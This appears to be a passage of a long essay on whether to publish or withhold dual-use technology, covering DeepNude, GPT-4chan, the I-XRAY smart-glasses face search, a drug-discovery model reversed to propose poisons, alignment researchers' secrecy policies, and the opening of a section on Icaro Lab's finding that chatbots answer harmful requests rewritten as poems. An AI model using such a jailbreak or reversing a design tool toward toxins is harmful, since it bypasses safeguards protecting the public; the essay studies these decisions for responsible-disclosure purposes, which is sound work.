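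Better technology drove most of the later growth. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous message board 4chan, reports that the older deepfake communities relied mainly on face-swapping software that took considerable expertise. It also reports that diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion, then made abuse much easier and more common. Undressing tools would therefore probably be widespread today even if Alberto had kept his to himself. But the women in the Telegram channels were targeted years earlier, and withholding the tool might have spared many of them.

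Several counts show how large the business has become:

| Published | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Visits to four undressing websites over a few months | Tens of millions |
| 2025 | Services dedicated to making fake intimate images | More than 200 |
| 2026 | Undressing apps in Google's and Apple's app stores | 55 and 47 |
| 2026 | Sexually explicit AI services on the freelance marketplace Fiverr | 593 |

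The figures come, in order, from Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a Tech Transparency Project report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), and *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* by Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman. They measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The Fiverr figure also includes services that may involve no real person, although 82.8% of them offered features that could be used for deepfakes. None of the four counts measures how many of today's tools descend from DeepNude.

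### GPT-4chan: the host cut off access

The platform that hosted the model GPT-4chan cut off access to it; its maker, Yannic Kilcher, didn't withdraw it. Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained the model on 3.3 million threads from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism, and then let bots running on it write more than 30,000 posts there. On 3 June 2022 he released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), and several of them posted copies elsewhere.

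Hugging Face took several days to block downloads of Kilcher's model. Users argued with him on the model's page, in a discussion that began when KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked why he had let the bots post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied there that the company disapproved of the experiment but would keep the model up because researchers could learn from it. The company had only switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser. Users objected that the downloads were more dangerous, because they allowed anyone to produce such posts by the thousand. The company then hurried out a way to restrict access and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether, as Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) reports.

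Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. One of its staff, Lewis Tunstall, later wrote that the access controls had not been ready and that the company should probably have asked him to wait. Waiting a few days would have prevented most of those 1,400 downloads. Kurenkov points out that Kilcher could also have managed access himself, because he was already asking researchers to write to him for the logs of the bots' conversations. Kilcher held back the code that made the bots post, and defended releasing the rest by challenging his critics to name one person the model had harmed. That is a poor test a few days after a release, when the harm may not have happened yet or nobody may have traced it to the model.

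### How much withdrawal achieves

Both cases suggest that withdrawal after release achieves little, as do later attempts to remove harmful material. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short notice period, which users spent organising an archive. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Anyone planning a withdrawal should probably not announce the date beforehand.

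Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied a larger disruption in spring 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, real or fake, and one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed a week later. For each of three other forums, they estimated what activity would have been without the two events, using a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar course beforehand. They found no significant fall on any of the three. One forum's deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than estimated after the events, and a 4chan board used mainly to request such images averaged 3,294 more.

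The result is only limited evidence about tools, because people who lose a website can find another meeting place, but people who lose a program may not be able to replace it. Activity on the first forum also began to rise in March, before either event, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the new law or of British rules that took effect at about the same time. The study does show that determined users keep looking when a supplier disappears, and copies of DeepNude were available for its users to find.

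Even so, withdrawing DeepNude probably did some good. It closed a website that half a million people had just visited, so anyone who still wanted the app had to look for pirated copies that might infect their computers. It also ended Alberto's official work on the app, which he had planned to make faster and extend to pictures of men. Nobody knows how many curious visitors gave up, because nobody counts the people who fail to find a program. The creators then undid some of this good by selling DeepNude for $30,000. If Alberto had refused the money and deleted his files, pirated copies would still have circulated, but he would not have given a stranger the right to continue the business.

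Withdrawing a tool works best when few people have a copy and the tool can't run without its maker. By the end of DeepNude's first week, many people had copies that could run without its maker. A maker who releases a doubtful tool at all has good reason to run it only on their own server, where they can switch it off for everyone.

### I-XRAY: four days of coding, a month of deciding

Unlike Alberto, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, the students who built I-XRAY, deliberated before going public. According to *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024), they wrote the software in four days and then took a month to decide whether to post a video of it. "We talked to quadruple the people we normally do," Nguyen said. He didn't say who these people were or what they advised, so it is hard to tell whether any of them worked with stalking victims. Still, the students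 seem to have consulted other people much more than Alberto did.

They posted the video in September 2024, and it drew more than 20 million views within weeks. It showed Ardayfio greeting a stranger at a railway station by name and pretending they had met through a charity. The glasses were an ordinary Ray-Ban Meta model, which the students' software connected to a face search engine and public databases of personal details. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reports that Nguyen said from the start that they would not release the code. The students also told Henkel and Kremer that they didn't intend to make money from I-XRAY, though they hoped to build companies in future.

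Nguyen and Ardayfio called I-XRAY an awareness campaign. Almost nobody they spoke to beforehand had heard of PimEyes, the face search engine they used, or knew that a name could lead so easily to a home address. Ardayfio reasoned that the people who now knew about such technology outnumbered those who might abuse it by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen also hoped the video would lead the government to change its policy on public databases.

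Ardayfio's calculation compares numbers of people when it should compare harms and benefits. A single stalker who finds an address can do terrible damage, while a viewer who learns about face search and does nothing gains very little. The video could also have given stalkers the idea, but according to Henkel and Kremer, people had reportedly already used PimEyes to stalk women and girls. If the likely abusers know about a service and their targets don't, publicity helps the targets more, provided they can protect themselves.

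The students therefore published instructions for removing oneself from face search engines and address databases, and for guarding against identity theft. In one test, I-XRAY failed to identify Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, because he had opted out of PimEyes, according to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*. But the guide overstated the effect of removal in saying that it made the technology immediately ineffective. According to a note at the end of the guide, some readers had been unable to remove themselves from one of the address services. Privacy experts also doubted that anyone could disappear entirely from face search, and the students conceded that new engines might not let people opt out.

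The students also tested the glasses on strangers without their consent. They tried to remove identifying details from the demonstration video, but 404 Media easily identified at least one of the strangers. Withholding the code could not protect people exposed by the publicity. The students could have shown the same thing with volunteers.

### When the parts are public services

Withholding I-XRAY's code might seem pointless, since every part of the tool was already on the market and the students had published a list of the parts. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) named all five technologies in its first version, in October 2024. Nguyen and Ardayfio later removed the list for reasons of "public security and privacy" and invited researchers to apply for details through a form, a simple kind of managed access. By then other people had saved the first version. The removal guide also still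 had to name the services that readers should opt out of, which gives away part of the list, as advice on protecting people from a tool often does.

The students withheld the program that connected the parts and ran them automatically. Without it, an abuser has to search by hand or write new software. Four days of work would not stop a competent programmer, but most jealous former partners lack that skill and could easily have used a free download. Large technology companies could have sold glasses that identify strangers, but according to 404 Media they had declined to release any because of the danger. By releasing a finished program, the two students could have ended that restraint, much as one team's decision did with GPT-2.

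Dependence on outside services also gives those services some control. PimEyes banned the students' accounts after the video appeared, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have 'irreversible consequences'*. No company could block someone with a copy of DeepNude, which needed nobody's permission to run. But the ban is only modest evidence of control, because the students had announced what they were doing under their own names. A stalker who built a private version would not announce it, so PimEyes would have to recognise the account from its searches alone. Even a careful study could easily miss such a version, because it would have no public channels like those where Sensity counted the Telegram bot's members and pictures. Opting out has the advantage of working against every tool that relies on the same search engine, including unknown ones.

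## A small drug-discovery company that reversed its own model (2021–2022)

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs for rare and neglected diseases. Its staff set software that normally avoids poisonous molecules to look for them instead, and the software proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. The staff published a warning but left out the molecules and the details of how they had generated them. Two years later, the makers of I-XRAY handled a less alarming result in much the same way, showing the public what their tool could do but keeping the program to themselves.

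### An experiment for a conference talk

The company got the idea from an invitation to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The invitation came from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that might affect the treaties banning such weapons. The company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but its staff later wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us".

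Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, reproduces the email that started the experiment. On 27 August 2021 Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, wrote to Fabio Urbina, a scientist there, that he needed examples of misuse for a closed online meeting in mid-September, a little over two weeks away. He said he was "totally open to ideas".

The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to any that look toxic. For the talk, Ekins and Urbina had it favour those instead. It proposed known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, as well as many new molecules that it predicted would be deadlier than one of the most lethal agents ever made.

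Both men found this uncomfortable and, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided against narrowing the list down by computer or testing any of the substances. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told the magazine that they were right, because once they had demonstrated the threat "their obligation was not to push it any further". Stopping early is a stronger safeguard than keeping a finished result secret, because it leaves no result to leak.

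### Why a list of candidates is not a weapon

The software produced descriptions of molecules, and the company made none of them. The new ones might not be poisonous. Urbina told The Verge that some of the predictions would be wrong, though he feared that some of the molecules really were more potent than existing weapons. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, a critical reply from within the discipline, points out that drugs that should work, and even do in the test tube, often fail in clinical trials. A poison chosen by computer could fail in the same way.

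Someone would then have to choose a candidate and make it. Choosing one requires knowledge of chemistry, and some molecules have no practical production route. Regulators and suppliers also watch the ingredients of known chemical weapons. According to Ekins's 2024 slides, all the compounds already fall under the control lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. To turn a small sample of a very toxic compound into a weapon, its maker would also have to produce enough of it, keep it stable and deliver it, none of which a toxicity score measures.

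Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig, who works on quantitative cancer research at Johns Hopkins University, thought that producing candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, concludes more narrowly that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool and how much it then offers them, but not that any particular molecule was toxic.

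By stopping early, the company left Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's criticism unanswered. It could have answered her by working out how to make a few of the molecules and testing them, but that would also have brought it much closer to having a weapon. A researcher with this kind of finding often can't prove the danger without adding to it, and has to accept that some sceptics will stay unconvinced.

### How the authors decided what to publish

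The company first presented its result to a closed meeting of scientists and disarmament experts, about six months before the public heard of it. After the talk, two specialists joined Ekins and Urbina as co-authors: Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, who works on arms control at Spiez Laboratory. They knew far more than the company did about weapons and the officials who try to control them.

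Urbina told The Verge that the group had gone "back and forth" over whether to publish. They had looked for earlier discussion of this kind of misuse and found almost none, which was a reason to speak up, but they did not want to give anyone the idea. They seem to have decided to publish because the work had been so easy. Urbina thought that a programmer with some machine-learning experience could build something similar from free software in a productive weekend. If so, a hostile group might already be thinking about it, and he wanted to get ahead of them.

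The maker of DeepNude also argued that somebody else would soon do the same thing. This is a better argument for publishing a warning than for releasing a product. If others can repeat the work, a warning gives the people who might prevent harm a chance to prepare, while a finished tool only saves abusers some effort.

The researchers also feared that a single incident could turn excitement about AI-designed drugs into talk of AI-designed poisons and drive investors away from their industry.

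They published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. It gave the number of molecules, the time taken and the general idea, but showed the new molecules only as points and bars on charts, without their structures. The journal's reviewers got the details of the method, but readers did not. This was managed access on a very small scale, which let somebody outside the company check the work.

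In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, an undated set of slides, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the commentary before the authors submitted it. The authors had already censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal mistakenly released the commentary before telling the authors, so anyone who plans to brief officials just before publication should probably do it earlier than seems necessary.

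The company's work received far more review than Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had when he announced it, and DeepNude's maker apparently had no review at all. But nearly all the review of the company's work came after the experiment. Ekins now advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they start, and to ask "Should the work even be done?"

### The objection that the warning spread the idea

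The researchers withheld the details of their finding (a data hazard, in Bostrom's terms) but published the underlying idea (an idea hazard), which carried much of the risk. It takes only one sentence to explain that software built to avoid poisons can also look for them, and Urbina told interviewers that the rest was fairly easy to replicate. Newspapers, broadcasters and podcasts then spread the idea around the world.

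Ekins has raised this objection himself. In undated slides, he notes that publishing led to more engagement with dual-use risks, and then asks, "should it have even happened?"

The commentary reached people with the power to act on it, though this doesn't prove that it made anyone safer. The company briefed the White House in the month the commentary came out. In June, Ekins's team spoke to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty invited the team to a workshop, and the FBI telephoned. Companies also got in touch with business proposals, so the warning did the firm no obvious harm.

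How much the commentary revealed depends on how obvious the idea already was. Von Csefalvay writes that "just about anyone" who has used such methods in drug design knows that they can be reversed to cause harm. The company's experience only partly supports this. Its staff had spent years predicting toxicity without thinking of misuse, but once Spiez Laboratory asked about it, they found an answer quickly. Press coverage raises the same question for everyone, including people who want to do harm.

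The researchers assumed that people who want to cause harm had probably already asked the question, while most of their own well-meaning colleagues had not. That seems reasonable, since someone who wants to hurt people looks for ways to do it, but the researchers had no direct evidence, and it would be hard to get any.

### The objection that the danger was overstated

Other critics thought there was little to warn about. Von Csefalvay puts the chance of an AI-designed chemical weapon ever becoming a practical threat at "very, very low". Existing agents are lethal enough, so he sees little reason to invent a new one, and a model that predicts toxicity can't provide most of what a weapon-maker needs to know. He commends the researchers for discussing the morality of their experiment, but thinks they proposed controls for a problem they had not shown to exist. His main worry is that headlines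 about killer molecules will lead to regulation that obstructs useful research and does nothing to stop a determined state.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology helped to make weapons. *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, a 2022 essay from Asimov Press, criticises the hyperbole surrounding the result.

Urbina and Ekins had already conceded much of this. Urbina told The Verge that he did not expect AI-driven chemical warfare "anytime soon" and mainly wanted researchers to be aware of the possibility. Ekins told Scientific American that the tools have a lot of value as well as a dark side. Their disagreement with von Csefalvay is mostly about whether a remote danger justifies the publicity, and they did not back down on that. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues followed the commentary with the letter *A teachable moment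 for dual-use* (2022) and two longer papers. One paper set out recommendations, and the other compared their situation with that of scientists before and after the Manhattan Project.

The two objections are hard to hold together. If the molecules would be useless to a weapon-maker, publicising the idea did little damage. If the idea was dangerous enough to hide, controls on the software deserve consideration. The objection to publishing gets stronger as the practical barriers fall, so the decision to publish could look sensible for 2022 and still be a poor precedent for a similar finding later.

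The company's researchers had called themselves naive, said that nobody trains people in their field to consider misuse, and recommended more ethics teaching. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Evans (2022) argues that training and good intentions are not enough, because institutional culture, economics and politics also shape which questions researchers ask. The company's history supports this. By Ekins's count it had won more than 20 research grants since 2016, yet by the researchers' account none of its work had worried them until a foreign government's laboratory invited the company to a conference.

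### The controls they proposed

The authors took OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 as their main example. OpenAI at first made people join a waiting list, then let them use the model through an application programming interface (API), which passes a user's requests to a model on the owner's servers without giving the user a copy. The authors suggested that owners of sensitive chemistry models could do the same and check applicants' credentials first. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could be set up to keep predicted toxicity low, and that its owner could limit who used it and how many molecules each person generated. Urbina liked that the owner could cut off a user at any time.

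The company promised to restrict any model it opened to outsiders or to provide access through an API. Its molecule generator was already a commercial product, so the company could choose its customers. The paper also proposed a code of conduct for companies in the field and a hotline for reporting people who design toxic molecules for no medical purpose.

These measures would stop a stranger from reversing the company's own software, but they can't stop anyone from building a substitute out of free parts, which is what had alarmed Urbina. A state laboratory could build its own, and someone who knows no chemistry could do little with the results from either the company's software or a substitute. Access controls therefore matter mostly for people who have the skill to make a molecule but not to build the model. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are, or how many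 of them would want a weapon.

### Managed access in 2025 and 2026

The same proposal has since become common in biology. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit partnership, published *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) in response to a US government request for advice. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) reported that biosecurity experts commonly recommend managed access, usually through an API, for AI tools that help design biological molecules and systems. The paper argues that unless security experts tell developers which threats to guard against, it will remain unclear which tools merit managed access and who should run it.

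In the meantime, the makers of chemistry models set their own rules. *BatGPT-Chem* removed known hazardous molecules from its training data, then tested the model with 500 high-risk requests and found no known toxic, addictive or explosive molecules in the answers. It plans to screen both requests and outputs on its trial platform. The test is useful, but it looks for known hazards and would miss a newly invented poison. *HybridMolGen*, which presents a molecule generator, filters the output for predicted toxicity. It plans to offer an API and also to release the trained model, which would give up much of the control that an API provides.

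Removing dangerous examples may also protect less than it appears to. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, found that models could still extrapolate to the sensitive region when its data was left out. In the Collaborations experiment, the software had also proposed known weapons that were absent from its training data. Campbell and her colleagues instead add errors to the molecular structures in the sensitive part of a dataset. A model trained on the altered data makes erratic predictions there and tends to understate real differences. This could suit a small firm, which could share the altered data without vetting anyone, but it doesn't protect against the use of accurate data that others have already published. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) discuss protecting biological data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

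A firm the size of Collaborations could run its own managed access scheme today. Putting a model behind an API is routine programming, and a small company can get to know a few dozen customers. Vetting strangers would be harder, because the company would have to decide alone which reasons for using the tool are good enough and how to check that applicants are telling the truth. A shared service that vetted applicants for many developers would help small firms most, so EBRC's unanswered question about who should run managed access schemes is important to them.

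The company's hardest decision in 2022 was whether to tell people that the reversal was possible. Even a very good API access scheme would not have settled this, because an API can't control who hears that information. The company also had no plans to offer anyone the reversed model, so there was nothing to apply for.

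## Capability ideas kept private by alignment researchers

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could keep its molecules secret, but not the idea that had produced them. Some alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have the same difficulty with ideas for making AI more capable. Studying how a model learns can suggest ways to make it learn faster, and some of these researchers keep such ideas to themselves.

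### When the feared harm is faster progress

These researchers worry about a better training method because well-meaning engineers would use it, whereas a jailbreak does damage when someone malicious uses it. If the leading companies all adopted the method, more powerful systems would arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. Vetting readers for bad intentions therefore does little good, since a friendly colleague might spread the idea by mentioning it at a conference.

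Withholding a capability idea makes sense only if extra time is valuable, the idea would speed up AI progress, and nobody else is about to publish it. People who worry about fast progress still disagree about what to withhold. For instance, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that publishing tests of what AI agents can do significantly lowers the risk from powerful AI, even if the results attract more investment.

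### Conjecture's rules for secrets

In July 2022 the start-up Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, one of the few detailed attempts to turn this worry into rules. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 three years earlier, was in charge of applying them. The policy covers only information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Staff had to hide obvious things, such as code that trains networks faster. They also had to hide the company's interest in any published technique for faster training, since that interest might lead others to try it.

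Every project got one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing further |

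When a project began, its leader chose its secrecy level together with the "infohazard coordinator", Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Anything that might conceivably make AI more capable started as secret by default. Anyone proposing to make an existing project secret had to persuade the coordinator and usually the project's leader.

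Leahy also settled most disputes. If someone on a secret project wanted to let in a new person, the other members could object, and Leahy ruled on the objection. He could veto a person whom everyone else had accepted, but only if he knew something they didn't. Anyone who leaked deliberately would be fired, and Leahy judged whether a leak was deliberate. If he was the suspect, the next person in line would decide, possibly with outside help.

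Conjecture used a short calculation to justify keeping secrets from its own staff. If each of *n* people independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, the chance that nobody leaks is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%. At 95%, a leak is more likely than not once 14 people know. Lapses aren't really independent, since colleagues share documents and habits, but the calculation shows why telling the whole company is risky even when everyone seems trustworthy.

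Conjecture's rules made secrecy much easier to start than to end, because one worried member could keep a project from the public however many colleagues wanted to publish it. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, since the group becomes as cautious as its most cautious member. It prevents rash releases but can also keep useful safety work unpublished. The trusted outsiders could not overrule that member, and Conjecture was still recruiting them when it published the policy. The rules are also much clearer about who decides than about how to tell whether an idea is dangerous.

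Conjecture expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on staff, especially those who socialised mostly with coworkers. It considered giving people on secret projects a confidant who would know the outline of the work but not the details. A researcher working alone may need one even more.

### MIRI's earlier policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the researcher who changed Leahy's mind about GPT-2 worked, had adopted a broader policy in 2018. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Unlike Conjecture, which restricted what its own employees told each other, MIRI wanted its researchers to share ideas internally and consider the dangers before publishing. Soares reported that they had been shying away from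 ideas that might be useful for capabilities work, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats.

He also argued that it is very hard to tell in advance which insights will make AI stronger. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed limits on the error, makes computer arithmetic more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A theory of safe AI could similarly make systems more trustworthy without making them stronger, or it could lead to stronger methods.

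Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and that a long delay gave other people more time to find the same thing. The default had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, for example, said when he joined that his research would remain public. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had kept private had largely failed.

### What individual researchers say

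Researchers rarely describe an idea they have held back, and they seldom report later whom they asked or whether the idea became public. Logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is a partial exception. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Soares says that machine-learning researchers don't use it, so the precaution looks excessive in hindsight.

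Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has more reason than most to be careful about what he publishes. He believes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than today's language models, and that somebody will eventually work it out or reinvent it. *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, instead describes research on reward functions, which define the outcomes a learning system treats as good, and on the human instincts, such as compassion, that might inspire a safe reward function. He publishes this work so that future developers can find it when they need it. His choice of topic leaves him with less to withhold, though he doesn't give that as his reason.

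In September 2026 Byrnes deleted an item about reverse-engineering a region of the midbrain from his public *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*. The only reason he gave was that the parts he didn't yet understand were not helpful for AGI safety, though the deletion could easily be mistaken for an attempt to withhold a hazardous idea.

When an idea might speed up AI, Byrnes would ask whether other researchers will probably find and publish it before AI transforms the world. If they will, he suggests it may make sense to sit on the idea and work on something else until they do, even if it has some value for safety. If the idea turns out to be wrong, little is lost by waiting. This advice is sensible for someone with plenty of other work, but harder to follow for a student whose only good result is the one they would be withholding.

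The same question arises for attempts to copy a whole human brain in software. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that a project powerful enough to succeed would produce dangerous partial copies on the way. But it acknowledges that the project could add little harmful information if another group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms.

### The dispute over interpretability

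Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model to learn how it produces its answers. Understanding a machine often helps people improve it, so in 2023 some of these researchers began to ask whether they should publish their work. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that a paper on H3, a new language-model design, helped start the discussion because safety researchers feared that interpretability work had led to the design.

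Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, cited two recent papers on improving models. Both papers' authors confirmed that work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it, had been a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing riskier findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

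Some who replied thought even this was too cautious. They argued that a published finding helps interpretability proportionally far more than it helps capabilities, because very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on making AI stronger. Improving training is difficult even for people who are trying hard, so someone who isn't trying is unlikely to do it by accident. Secrecy would also hold back interpretability tools, which get better as thousands of users complain about them and fix them. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post relayed the argument that having AI six months more advanced in five years would be worth it if developers could by then easily look inside their models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, added that newcomers working alone worry about this far too much, because an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to produce a real advance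 in capabilities.

Lucius Bushnaq agreed that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, but he thought this was only because it was still so poor. He thought alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build far stronger systems. A commenter made a similar argument by comparing the field to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. The commenter thought researchers would often learn what an insight was good for only years after publishing it, when nobody could take it back. A run of harmless papers is only mildly reassuring, because a few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm.

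The two sides could both be right, because they were partly estimating different things. One commenter suspected that almost no individual had substantially affected AI progress. Another replied that publishing norms for the whole field might change its speed by around 10%, which could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. For someone deciding whether to publish a single paper, that paper's effect matters most, unless the decision is likely to set an example.

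Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. The commenter who recalled the alarm over H3 didn't think the paper should change anyone's mind much either way. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits long study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to others, with many fundamental improvements. Much of that study may have been looser than typical interpretability work, but the example still weakens the claim that understanding models has no effect on capabilities. The essay's author wants interpretability to lead to more such improvements, the outcome Bushnaq feared.

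Mechanistic interpretability researchers continue to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors include Nanda and Bushnaq, sets out the field's unsolved questions. Publishing questions reveals less than publishing answers, so Bushnaq may not have changed his mind.

For most interpretability findings, the case for publishing seems stronger than the case for withholding, because colleagues can use the work immediately and it is unclear how it would lead to harm. The case for publishing is weaker when the researcher can already see how to use a finding to build a cheaper or more powerful model. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, suggested that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish.

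### Telling a valuable secret from a worthless one

Beren Millidge, who used to work at Conjecture, at first favoured secrecy but changed his mind. He writes in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that he often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, then learned what it was and recognised it from the literature, where it had produced mixed results. They had rarely searched properly, because they saw little point in checking whether an idea was new if they didn't intend to pursue it. Claiming to have a dangerous secret also made them look clever and responsible, and nobody could prove them wrong. Conjecture had wanted access to secrets to carry no status. Millidge saw access become a mark of rank, though he doesn't name the organisation where this happened.

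He would accept that an idea is hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. The idea must also be little known in the field and have no use for safety. These conditions would rule out a lot of wishful thinking, but testing an idea at scale may require building the system its inventor fears. Byrnes objected that a component of a new kind of AI might do nothing impressive until somebody invents the other components.

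A commenter on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum post sharing Millidge's essay, raised another objection, arguing that a few compact ideas, such as quantum mechanics or the use of gradient descent to train very deep networks, lie behind enormous amounts of later work. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone recognise such an idea in advance, and most people who think they have one are mistaken. An outsider should therefore be sceptical of such claims at first, and less so if the researcher has searched the literature, run a small test and shown the idea to someone able to criticise it. Byrnes credits a colleague with catching a critical mistake in a draft about social instincts, which he then completely rewrote. He might not have discovered the mistake if he had kept the draft secret.

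A confidential reader has to be trustworthy as well as knowledgeable. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, Ruthenis (2023) proposes that people not pass on information if the person who told them considers it dangerous to spread ("exfohazardous"), even if they disagree. Ruthenis sees a weakness in this rule, which is that a listener may half-remember an idea, let it steer their own research, and later sincerely believe that they found it independently.

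*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* discusses storing findings in private, time-stamped repositories. If somebody else later published the same idea, the researcher could use the record to show that they had it first. Outsiders could then see whether an idea that had once seemed dangerous turned out to matter. But the researcher would have to reveal the failed ideas too, because someone who deposited fifty ideas and revealed only the one that worked would misleadingly appear to have great foresight. Even a complete record would come too late to help with the original decision, though it would help people judge the researcher's next claim.

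### Rediscovery when AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the research at leading companies, which probably means that many withheld ideas are rediscovered sooner. Many AI agents trying variations on a training method are likely to find any improvement that is simple to describe and takes few resources to test. An idea may stay secret longer if testing it requires an enormous training run or new measurements of the brain, because adding more agents doesn't remove those obstacles. It is hard to tell how much sooner ideas are now rediscovered, because companies that find a withheld idea may also keep it to themselves.

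The drawbacks of secrecy that Soares listed start immediately, so secrecy is harder to justify for an idea that AI agents could find within two months. That delay may matter more, though, when the whole field is moving quickly.

AI also makes it easier to check whether an idea deserves to be secret. Millidge described a proper literature search as gruelling, but an AI system can do much of it quickly and may also be able to run a small experiment. However, asking a company's chatbot about a secret way to improve AI sends the idea to a business that could profit from it. Byrnes shows nearly all his finished drafts to language models, which is reasonable for work he is about to publish. Someone who wants to keep an idea private would do better to use an open-weight model on their own computer, even if it gives worse advice.

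## The jailbreak poems that Icaro Lab did not publish (2025)

In November 2025 Icaro Lab, a joint project in Rome of the AI safety evaluation company DexAI and Sapienza University, reported that many chatbots will answer harmful requests rewritten as poems. The group published its success rates but withheld the poems, much as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had published its idea but withheld its molecules. It is less clear what secrecy protected in Icaro Lab's case, because anyone can try writing a poem, whereas turning a predicted molecule into a weapon takes a chemist and a laboratory. Withholding the poems also made the results hard to check.

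### Twenty poems and 25 models

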